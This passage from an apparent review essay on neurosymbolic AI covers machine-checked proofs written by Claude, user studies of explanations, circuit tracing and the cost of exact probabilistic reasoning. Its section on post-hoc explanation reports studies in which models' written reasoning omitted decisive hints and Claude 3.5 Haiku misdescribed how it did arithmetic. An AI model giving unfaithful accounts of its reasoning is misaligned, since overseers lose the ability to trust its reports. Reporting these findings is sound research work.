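1. An automatic procedure converted each test into a specification, which says that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the test program crash with a memory error.
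2. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled program meets this specification.
3. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified the proof.

The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files. In those cases the guarantee covers only the repaired code, not older versions still in use.

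Each proof has a precise scope. It covers every input up to the size limit, which no amount of testing could do. But it leaves out a lot:

- The library may give wrong results. A sorting function that returns its list unsorted never crashes.
- The library may contain functions that the test program never calls.
- The proof concerns machine code for RISC-V processors. Most laptops and phones use other types, for which a compiler produces different code.
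- The test programs do only one thing at a time, so the proof does not cover errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once.

A stronger specification can deal with the first of these gaps. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published description of its data format. The proof covers correct behaviour as well as crashes, but it depends on an accurate translation of the description into logic.

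Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the hard part. Both work for Runtime Verification, a company that offers verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the 123 libraries support it. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic engineer had Claude rewrite some of the company's software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. But a proof about a Lean version of a program applies to the original only if the two behave alike. Anthropic's library proofs avoid this problem because they are about the compiled code itself.

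### Who gets the credit

People disagree about whether these results count as successes for neurosymbolic AI. Chiatti and colleagues count both AlphaProof and language models that use tools, because they hold that the symbolic part can be any computer program. Belle and Marcus also count models that run code. They complain that developers don't always acknowledge the role of such tools, which leads people to believe that language models can reason reliably without them. In a 2025 essay, Marcus claims that the models o3 and Grok 4 "accidentally vindicated" neurosymbolic AI.

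The opposing view is that these are general-purpose networks that use tools, much as a mathematician uses a calculator. The OpenAI papers give this view some support, since more than half came without any Lean code. The shift from AlphaProof to Claude also gives it some support, since AlphaProof had a network trained specifically to propose Lean steps and a search program built around it, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model.

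One way to judge the symbolic part's contribution is to imagine the system without it. Without Lean, Alpöge and Claude might still have found their argument, but readers would have had little reason to believe its 250,000 pages. The checker's clearest contribution here was certainty that the argument was correct. It may also have contributed to the discovery, because, as Marra and colleagues note, developers also use solvers and proof checkers to train models, and a trained model keeps what it learned even when the tool is removed.

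Belle and Marcus also say in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. The difference matters for transparency because a solver derives its answer from the formulas it receives, while a Python program can simply print an answer that the model has already worked out internally. The record would then show a program that ran correctly, but not the reasoning, which would have taken place in the network.

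| System | What a person can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a logic solver | The formulas and every step from them to the result | Why the model chose those formulas |
| Language model with a code interpreter | The programs and their results | Why the model wrote them, and whether its answer depends on them |
| AlphaProof | Every step of the finished proof | Why the network tried each step |

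If all of these systems count as neurosymbolic, the field can claim some of the most impressive results in AI, but it can promise only that people can check certain parts of what a system produced, not that they will see how it reached its output. If they don't count, the original promise of transparency still applies to systems like DeepProbLog, which have no comparable results. Under either definition, what a user can see in a given system depends on whether the answer has to pass through the symbolic part, as it does with a solver, or can bypass it.

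### Symbolic steps as checkpoints

Yang proposes building language models in which important decisions cannot bypass the symbolic part. Most of the network would stay opaque, but at several points its computation would have to pass through a checkpoint that holds a value people can understand. Changing that value would necessarily change everything computed from it.

Yang's example is a customer-service system that handles refunds, with a checkpoint at the refund amount. Suppose a customer bought two mugs for $40 each and reports that one arrived broken, but the network takes both to be broken:

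1. The network reads the message and the order, and enters $80 at the checkpoint.
2. A company rule holds any refund above $50 for review.
3. An employee reads the message and changes the amount to $40.
4. The system pays out $40, because the payment step takes its amount from the checkpoint.

An ordinary language model might write "refund: $40" in its reasoning and still send $80 to the payment system, because nothing forces the two figures to agree. Checking the payment before it goes out would catch the error but not show where it arose. With several checkpoints, such as one for the number of broken items and another for the price, the employee could see that the system had misread the message rather than the price list. This is why Yang wants more than the single layer of concepts in a concept bottleneck model.

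The checkpoints would have the same weaknesses as other named concepts. For example, if the network misread a message about two broken mugs as reporting only one, the $40 amount would look reasonable and pass without review.

Yang reports no experiments, and acknowledges that existing systems of this kind use small networks and handle only narrow tasks. One such system, NLProlog, answers questions through a chain of readable proof steps and uses a network to judge how similar the terms in each step are. A general-purpose model would need named values for almost any subject. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge in logic, never reached that goal. Yang suggests merging existing symbolic databases instead, but some knowledge may not fit into exact categories. How close two words are in meaning, for example, is a matter of degree, unlike whether a refund amount is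 correct. Yang would leave judgements of degree to the neural network.

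## Whether people understand the explanations, and how end-to-end networks compare

A trace can be short, faithful and full of named concepts and still not help its reader. Only experiments with people can show whether a trace helps, and there are few such experiments on neurosymbolic systems.

### What the reviews found

Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, searched more than 10,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2021 and 2022. They kept 54 neurosymbolic papers whose main aim was to make AI more trustworthy, all but two of them about interpretability. They point to only five with user studies, and such studies follow no common standard. Citing earlier work, they note that researchers generally judge for themselves whether their systems are interpretable. Papers often don't check whether an explanation matches what the system did.

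Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, assessed the explainability of 191 studies from across the field. For each study, they asked whether a person can read what passes from the neural part to the symbolic part, and whether a person can follow how the system reaches its decision. On a five-category scale, 74 studies fell in the lowest category, 110 in the next, and seven in the top three.

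The standard is harsh, since Zhang and Sheng put one system in the lowest category even though it applies explicit rules to concepts such as colours and shapes. Their reason is that an unreadable network predicts those concepts. The driving system with its one-line rule would probably get the same rating. These ratings are the opinion of two researchers who read the papers, so they don't measure what any user understood.

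Much of the field is not mainly concerned with interpretability. *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024* (Colelough and Regli, 2025) reviewed 167 papers and found that 28% dealt with explainability and trustworthiness, compared with 63% for learning and inference. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting Its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton et al., 2022) scored studies of language tasks on five promises, including interpretability, and found that systems that compile logic into the network did best overall.

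In *Symbols and Neurons*, the largest and newest of these reviews, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) covered 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 and still found human-subject studies scarce. They want researchers to report faithfulness and rule violations alongside accuracy, and to test high-stakes systems with users or auditors. They nevertheless conclude that the benefits of symbolic explanations outweigh their drawbacks in many critical applications. Some of these benefits are plain without a user study, since a rule is easier to store, compare between versions and show to an auditor than a heat map. The evidence that people also understand the rule better is thin.

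### Whether people can learn from learned rules

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding test for machine learning. A program passes only if people who study what it has learned get better at the task themselves. Researchers now measure this as

benefit = average score after studying the machine's explanations − average score after studying examples alone

Rules from inductive logic programming passed this test in earlier trials on relations, a game and a sorting method. But in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that a learned rule helped people if it fell within what they call a cognitive window, and left people significantly worse off than learning without help if it fell outside. Roughly, an explanation is within the window if it is simple enough to take in and following it takes less effort than solving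 the problem without it.

Some of these trials relied on experts to write templates that turned the logic into plain English, which takes work for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models do the translation instead. Participants had to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the gates that might be faulty into two equal groups. If four gates are equally likely to be faulty, a test that splits them two and two provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and three provides 0.81 bits.

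The analysis covered 144 people: 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also read the machine-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits, for water pipes with a blockage and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks. Language models had rated this kind of machine-written explanation above the templates from earlier trials, so such ratings are a poor substitute for a test with people.

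The experts' explanations may have helped some participants. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those who had read the explanations did better on the circuits than those who had seen only examples. This result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs to be tested in a separate trial. Participants also read English text about the learned programs rather than the programs themselves, so the experiment tested the translation as much as the rules.

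### Finding mistakes in a chain of reasoning

An engineer who reads a trace often wants to know where it went wrong. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, studied this skill with 125 university students. Each student saw ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats, judged whether each solution was correct, and named the faulty step if it was not:

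| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph of the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students with any of the three interactive formats did significantly better than those with plain text, but the interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in correct judgements. No two formats differed significantly in time. Ordinary text in a better layout was enough to produce much of the gain. A more formal notation may add something, but this experiment can't show that it does.

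Nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The share of faulty steps that students found is therefore the better measure. The mistakes also came from a prepared collection, so the solutions do not show how a system reached its answer, and the study is only about how to present reasoning, whatever produced it.

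The students were most satisfied with the graph, found the code-like steps most engaging, and preferred the highlighted text for studying mathematics.

### More confidence, hardly better decisions

People can like an explanation, and trust the system more because of it, without making better decisions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

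In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's advice when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The share of such decisions rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance, so the gain came from people accepting correct advice more often.

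*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for predictions based on census and student data. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but participants followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation.

Those explanations were in ordinary language, and there is less evidence on rules. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment on stock trading in which the AI was sometimes confident and wrong. People over-relied on it more often after seeing similar examples than after seeing rules or a list of important inputs. This favours rules over examples, but not over lists of important inputs.

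*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared ways of explaining predictions about business processes. Rules did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI or how confident they were, but they offered a good balance of satisfaction and simplicity. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different prediction, seemed to improve performance more but were less satisfying and less simple. Developers who choose a style only by how much people like it could therefore miss the one that helps most.

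One reason explanations make so little difference is that people often don't need them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations contained information about the right answer, but people could get almost all of it from the text itself.

This is a problem for the car's trace, because a person has to look at the road to catch a false "red light", and by then they hardly need the car's classification. Explanations should help most when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a long calculation. The two studies of concept bottleneck models by Bogani and colleagues fit this idea, since people benefited only when the task was hard and they could easily identify the concepts.

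Access to the evidence may matter as much as the explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked facts with an AI's help. Those who said they relied on the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to read the underlying documents. This correlation doesn't establish that the explanations caused the reliance.

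Adding a person to an AI system doesn't reliably improve decisions. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) cite Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 370 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones. Scaraggi and colleagues suggest giving people and AI a shared vocabulary of named concepts. They use semi-autonomous driving and the sorting of security alerts only as examples to illustrate the design.

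### Explaining an end-to-end network after training

The alternative to designing a readable model is to study an ordinary network after training. The main tools are attributions, circuit tracing and, for language models, the reasoning the model writes out.

An attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, often as a heat map. Attribution methods work on almost any network without reducing its accuracy, but some are unfaithful to what the network computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers, which ruins its predictions. Two popular methods still produced much the same heat maps.

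Poor attributions can mislead people. In experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied an image classifier's decisions and then predicted its output on new images. Participants did worse with uninformative explanations than with none.

Still, a more faithful explanation doesn't always improve understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested 200 people with explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions in a task where prior knowledge didn't help, and not every difference in correctness affected how well they did. A neurosymbolic trace exactly follows the system's reasoning from concepts to output, but people may not understand it any better than a slightly inaccurate explanation.

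**Circuit tracing.** Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to follow a language model's internal steps on a single prompt:

1. They train a replacement for part of each layer. It does roughly the same job using a very large number of features, like those of a sparse autoencoder. People can often tell what a feature stands for, such as "Texas".
2. They give the model a prompt, such as a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and calculate how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer.
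3. They remove the weak links. What remains is a graph in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin".
4. They test the graph by changing features in the original model. If they swap "Texas" for "California", the answer should become "Sacramento", and it does.

The replacement model, used alone, predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time. Researchers can add the difference back as an error term for a given prompt, but that term remains unexplained. The graphs also don't show why the model attended to some earlier words and not others. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

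Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning, but it may not describe the computation that produces the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

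Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may differ, but the result shows that readable reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

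| Method | What it covers | Evidence on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trace through a reasoning layer | The steps from concepts to output | Exact for those steps, silent on how the network found the concepts |
| Attribution | The influence of each part of one input | Ranges from useful to almost unrelated to what the network learned |
| Circuit tracing | Many of the internal steps for one prompt | Replacement matches the model about half the time; useful graphs for about a quarter of prompts |
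| Written reasoning | Whatever the model writes down | Mentioned a decisive hint in 25% and 39% of cases |

These figures measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the methods. They do show that the neurosymbolic trace is exact for part of the computation, while the other methods give an incomplete or uncertain view of networks that weren't designed to be readable.

### Rudin's argument and the reply

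The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her argument has two main parts.

First, a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains. If it were, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. People who must rely on such an explanation therefore can't fully rely on the model either.

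The second is that readable models need not be less accurate, especially when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful measurements. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, but a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately.

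Research on neurosymbolic systems gives the second part some support. Michel--Delétie and Sarker found that many of the papers in their review claimed the best results yet on their tasks. Delvecchio and colleagues compared published results on realistic benchmarks, leaving out toy tasks that researchers had tailored to their own methods. The outcome depended on the task:

- To find relationships between people, places and other things in a document, the rule-learning system JMLR clearly beat a black-box model on one benchmark and roughly equalled it on others.
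- To check claims against evidence, QA-NatVer, which builds a proof for each verdict, was notably less accurate than its black-box counterpart. It had learned from a small training set.
- To detect misleading combinations of images and text, a system with an explicit rule was a few points behind, probably because its competitor used more advanced vision models.

The usual reply to Rudin is that the most capable models were not designed to be readable, and nobody knows how to build readable models that match them. The gap on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles between AlexNot's readable programs and the best language models shows how much performance a user might have to give up. Users of the most capable models must choose between an imperfect explanation and none. Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite a compromise by Gilpin and colleagues, who accept post-hoc explanations if users learn about the explanations'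 limits. Marra and colleagues add that explanations may be optional where people already have enough reason to trust a model.

Rudin's advice is about high-stakes decisions, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A bank that decides on loans from twenty numbers can try a readable model first and see whether it loses any accuracy, but a company that needs a general-purpose assistant has no readable model to try. Many neurosymbolic systems fall in between, because their rules are readable but the network that supplies the concepts is the kind of black box Rudin objects to.

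### The missing comparison

None of these user studies compares the two routes directly. A direct comparison would give one group a neurosymbolic system's trace and another group a post-hoc explanation of an end-to-end network doing the same task. The experiments on explanation styles come closest, but they only compare ways of presenting a prediction.

Comparisons that don't involve human participants give mixed results. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models recognized bird concepts far better than probes of an end-to-end network did, but on rsbench's driving task, DeepProbLog had little advantage over a plain network. The bottleneck models had learned from concept labels and DeepProbLog had not, so the advantage of a readable design may depend largely on having labelled concepts.

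A fair experiment would need two systems of about equal accuracy, since people might otherwise prefer the one that is right more often. Participants could see the same dashcam images with either kind of explanation, predict what each car would do on new images, and decide when to overrule it. Some images should show a pedestrian that the neurosymbolic car misidentifies as a red light. The car would be right to stop and its trace would look convincing, so the experiment would show whether people notice that the reason is wrong.

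## The computing cost of exact reasoning

The car's rule involves three concepts, so a computer has only eight combinations to consider. In other tasks, the number of combinations grows much faster. Two handwritten N-digit numbers consist of 2N images, each of which could show any of ten digits, so there are 10^(2N) possible readings. That is 100 for one-digit numbers, 10,000 for two-digit numbers and 100 million for four-digit numbers.

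Knowing the sum narrows down the possible digits, but too many combinations remain when the numbers are long. As van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues point out in *A-NeSI* (2022), 6 pairs of digits add up to 13, and 64 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 135. For 15-digit numbers, about 10¹⁵ pairs can fit a single sum. A computer checking a billion pairs per second would need more than eleven days for one training example.

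Checking one pair takes a single addition, but there are many pairs, and training has to repeat the whole calculation whenever the network's probabilities change.

### Counting with weights

The calculation is weighted model counting, which semantic loss also uses. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, illustrate it with the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c), where a is true with a probability of 0.5, b with 0.1 and c with 0.25. Four of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula:

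| a | b | c | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375 |
| true | false | true | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 |
| true | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| false | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 |
| **Total** | | | **0.475** |

Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of assignments, and 100 concepts have about 10³⁰.

This problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"). #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, when any proposed solution is quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in that class. Nobody knows such a method, and most experts doubt one exists. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, since anyone who knows the number of solutions also knows whether it is zero.

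Approximating the answer is also NP-hard, even if the result only has to be within a fixed percentage of the right answer with high probability. This means that a fast general method for doing so could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Training needs slopes as well as probabilities, and the slopes are just as hard to compute. The slope for a concept is the weighted count with that concept set to true minus the weighted count with it set to false. In the example, the formula has a probability of 0.925 if a is true and 0.025 if a is false, so the slope for a is 0.9.

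All of these results concern the worst case. If the experts are right, no method is fast on every formula, but many individual formulas are easy.

### How addition becomes easy

Addition is one of the easy cases, because people can add column by column and need to remember only the carry. The same trick works with probabilities. Suppose the label is 63, and the network reads the two numbers like this:

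| | Tens digit | Units digit |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 (0.7) or 3 (0.3) | 8 (0.9) or 3 (0.1) |
| Second number | 3 (1.0) | 5 (0.8) or 0 (0.2) |

1. The units column has to end in 3. This happens with 8 + 5, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and carries 1, and with 3 + 0, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and carries nothing.
2. The tens column has to come to 6. With the carry, this requires 2 + 3, which has a probability of 0.7. Without it, this requires 3 + 3, which has a probability of 0.3.
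3. The probability of 63 is therefore 0.72 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.51.

Each column has ten possible digits from each number and two possible carries, which makes 200 combinations. The total for N-digit numbers is 200N, so four-digit numbers require 800 combinations instead of 100 million.

A system can use this shortcut only if it finds it. In *DPNL*, Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) compared several systems on multi-digit addition. The rules they wrote for one system, Scallop, first combine the digits into whole numbers (10 × a + b for two digits), so they don't work column by column. Many problems also lack such a narrow link between their parts. In a Sudoku, for example, every cell shares rules with the other cells in its row, column and block.

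### Compiling rules into a circuit

Knowledge compilation is a general way to exploit whatever structure a formula has. In the example above, it would be wrong to work out the two halves of (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) separately and multiply them. That gives 0.55 × 0.925 ≈ 0.51 instead of 0.475, because both halves depend on b. A compiler avoids the error by splitting the formula into two cases:

(b ∧ c) ∨ (¬b ∧ a)

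If b is true, c must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. The two sides of each "and" now have no variables in common, so the computer can multiply their probabilities. The two sides of the "or" can never both be true, so it can add their probabilities. The result is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.475.

DeepProbLog builds its circuits through this kind of compilation. The rules stay the same during training, so a system compiles them once and feeds new probabilities into the same circuit for every example. Each evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

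The difficulty is now in the compilation, which is itself #P-hard. When many parts of a formula share variables, the compiler has to split it into nested cases, and the circuit grows exponentially in the worst case. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports circuits of 776 nodes for adding one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. Part of this growth comes from the number of possible sums, which rises from 19 to 1,999.

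### Where the time goes

Until recently, most systems evaluated their circuits one node at a time. Graphics processors helped little, because their speed comes from performing thousands of identical operations at once. KLay merges duplicate nodes and sorts the nodes into layers that each depend only on the one before, so the processor can compute a whole layer in one step.

Maene and colleagues timed the circuit and the neural network separately on four tasks, which shows how such programs divide their time. The figures are milliseconds for one training pass over 128 examples:

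| | 4 × 4 Sudoku | 4 × 4 grid paths | Label hierarchy | 12 × 12 Warcraft paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit nodes before KLay | 2,408 | 6,610 | 9,730 | 1,110,234 |
| Neural network, graphics processor | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| Circuit node by node, ordinary processor | 17.35 | 46.12 | 127.00 | 11,484.53 |
| Circuit with KLay, graphics processor | 0.46 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.59 |

The circuit takes at least 97% of the combined circuit and network time on every task with the older method, and between 36% and 84% with KLay. On Warcraft, KLay runs the circuit about 7,000 times faster, and the circuit then takes less time than the network. When Maene and colleagues moved the node-by-node method to the graphics processor, it became slower on all four tasks.

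KLay also cut the time for one pass through the two-digit addition training data from 323 seconds with DeepProbLog to 1.25 seconds. The answers are still exact, so much of the slowness that people associate with exact reasoning evidently came from the software.

In another experiment, Valentin and colleagues trained systems to identify plants from three leaf features, which have at most 120 combinations. DeepProbLog took 62 minutes and their own exact method took 10, even though a computer can easily list 120 combinations.

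Faster evaluation, however, does not shrink the circuit or remove the need to compile it. The addition circuit grew 80-fold from two digits to three. If it keeps growing at a similar rate, a speed-up of several hundred times allows for one or two extra digits.

### Searching only where necessary

DPNL avoids building a full circuit. It fixes one concept at a time and asks a checking program, called an oracle, whether the output is already settled:

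1. If every way of filling in the remaining concepts gives the right output, the search counts the probability of the whole group.
2. If none does, it discards the group.
3. If the oracle can't tell, the search fixes another concept and asks again.

When looking for two numbers that sum to 63, the search can rule out 8 and 4 as the units digits without trying any of the 100 pairs of tens digits, because 8 plus 4 is 12, which ends in 2 rather than 3. In a Sudoku, a repeated digit in the first row rules out every way of filling the rest of the board.

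The search gives the exact answer if it runs to the end, and if it stops early, it still gives limits that are certain to contain that answer. Suppose it has confirmed readings with a total probability of 0.50 and discarded others with a total of 0.44. The readings it has not yet checked total 0.06, so the true probability is between 0.50 and 0.56. An estimate of 0.53 is therefore wrong by at most 0.03.

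Valentin and colleagues tested this on digit addition, with a limit of 24 hours for training on up to four digits and 48 hours for eight. The table gives the percentage of correct sums, with the reasoning time per training example in brackets:

| Digits per number | DPNL, exact | DPNL, stopped early | DeepProbLog | A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.0 (0.030 s) | 91.2 (0.006 s) | 91.0 (0.478 s) | 89.5 (0.021 s) |
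| 3 | 87.4 (0.478 s) | 86.4 (0.027 s) | timed out | 77.1 (0.022 s) |
| 4 | 83.2 (6.134 s) | 82.7 (0.265 s) | timed out | 65.8 (0.027 s) |
| 8 | timed out | 72.3 (1.945 s) | timed out | 70.2 (0.035 s) |

Exact DPNL handles two more digits than DeepProbLog, but each extra digit still multiplies its running time by 13 to 16, probably because it does not combine equivalent cases. In the units column, for example, 8 + 5 and 9 + 4 both leave a 3 and carry 1, so the rest of the problem is the same. The column method would work through the rest once, but DPNL's search does so twice.

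Stopping early lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point on numbers of up to four digits and made the reasoning 5 to 23 times faster. At eight digits, the results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 26 percentage points) that the small lead over A-NeSI, which uses a learned approximation, is weak evidence of better accuracy. The short training given to all systems also put A-NeSI at a disadvantage on two to four digits. With 100 passes through the data, it reaches about 93% accuracy on four-digit numbers.

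The exact method timed out on 9 × 9 Sudoku boards, where the search space has 10⁸¹ grids. The version that stops early told valid boards from invalid ones with 75.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It started from a pretrained digit classifier and could spend up to 200 seconds on each test board.

Even guaranteed bounds on a probability can be too wide to be useful. On 4 × 4 boards, accuracy was at most about 53% when the search had 0.06 seconds or less per training example. It reached 88% at 0.08 seconds, and more time barely helped. Another version stops the search at a chosen relative error. For two-digit addition, Valentin and colleagues set this error to 0.5, which allows an estimate between two thirds and one and a half times the true probability. That is accurate enough for training but would be a poor basis for a safety decision.

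### Estimating the total

A system can sample readings at random according to the network's probabilities and count how many fit the label. The estimate is right on average, but early in training the network's predictions are close to random guesses. At most 10,000 of the 100 million readings of two four-digit numbers fit any given sum, so even for the most common sum, only about one draw in 10,000 fits. The other draws provide no information about which digits to prefer.

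Sampling works much better once the network has learned something. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt trained a network on four-digit addition with exact reasoning and, at each step, compared the exact gradients with those sampling would have produced. The sampled gradients began to match the exact ones only after about 700 steps of training with exact reasoning.

They also tested approximations on formulas that exact solvers could handle, taken from an annual contest for model-counting software. The score measures how closely the direction of the estimated slopes matches the exact direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Sampling with 10,000 draws scored between 0.00 and 0.04. Treating the parts of a formula as independent, as product fuzzy logic does, scored between 0.54 and 0.64. Their own method, WeightME, scored between 0.72 and 0.82 by using a solver to draw only assignments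 that satisfy the formula.

In a second test, they used the faster approximations to train on 33 of the easier contest formulas, and none of the approximations succeeded consistently. These formulas may be harder than those in typical applications. On a set of rules about objects in road scenes, the fuzzy method scored 0.92.

Scallop can limit its calculation to the few most probable ways of reaching an output, often just three. This works well when those few account for nearly all of the probability. Early in training they don't, and the user can't directly control how much the system leaves out. On two-digit addition, this version of Scallop averaged 83% in tests by Valentin and colleagues, and results varied widely between runs.

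**A learned approximation.** A-NeSI trains a second neural network to predict the result of the exact calculation:

1. It makes up a set of digit probabilities, such as those a half-trained digit classifier might produce.
2. It draws a definite digit for each position from these probabilities.
3. It applies the rule to these digits, which gives a sum.
4. It trains the second network to predict that sum from the probabilities in step 1.

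This needs no images, so the system can generate as many examples as needed. The second network then replaces the exact calculation while the digit classifier learns.

van Krieken and colleagues used this method to add 15-digit numbers. When the finished system took the most probable digits and added them by the ordinary rule, it got about 76% of the sums right. A classifier that recognizes 99% of digits would get 0.99³⁰, or 74%. When the second network predicted the sum instead, accuracy was between 55% and 62%, so it had not learned addition perfectly.

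A-NeSI's errors also push the classifier in slightly wrong directions during training. On 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, A-NeSI alone found the optimal route only 17% of the time. Combining it with random sampling raised the average to 68%, with six of the ten runs above 93% and the other four around 25%.

### Whether the approach can scale

Marra and colleagues list "probabilistic circuits and NeSy cannot scale" among the field's misconceptions. They accept that exact reasoning can be intractable but reply that this depends on the problem, and that developers can choose approximations where it is. Their strongest example is protein design. (Two of them have a direct interest in the question, since Genevès is also an author of *DPNL* and Schiex of the protein study.)

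A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common types, and the order of the types determines how the chain folds. Designers often start from the shape they want and look for a sequence that will fold into it. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. Defresne, Dessaux and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Neuro‐Symbolic AI for Protein Sequence Design*, present a system called EffieDes that divides the work:

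1. A neural network reads the desired shape. For every two positions that are close together, it produces a 20 × 20 table that scores each pair of amino acids.
2. The designer adds requirements, such as using no more than seven types of amino acid.
3. A solver looks for the sequence with the best total score that meets the requirements.

Training the network exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences. Defresne and colleagues instead compute, at each position of a known protein, the probability of the actual amino acid given all the others. Each position has 20 options, so a chain of 1,000 amino acids needs 20,000 comparisons instead of a sum over 20¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences.

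Finding the best sequence is still NP-hard. For smaller problems, the solver can prove that it has found the best one. For large proteins, the researchers used a faster method with a weaker guarantee about the score.

EffieDes has produced working proteins, including pairs designed to bind to each other but not to copies of themselves. In tests in bacteria, 12 of 14 EffieDes pairs bound, compared with 2 of 10 from ProteinMPNN, a neural network that chooses amino acids one at a time and cannot revise its earlier choices. The EffieDes designs also scored better at favouring mixed pairs over identical ones, by ProteinMPNN's own scoring.

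This is good evidence that a neurosymbolic system can handle large, useful problems. Marra and colleagues write that the training method works for several thousand interacting amino acids, but the proteins Defresne and colleagues used for training had at most 1,000.

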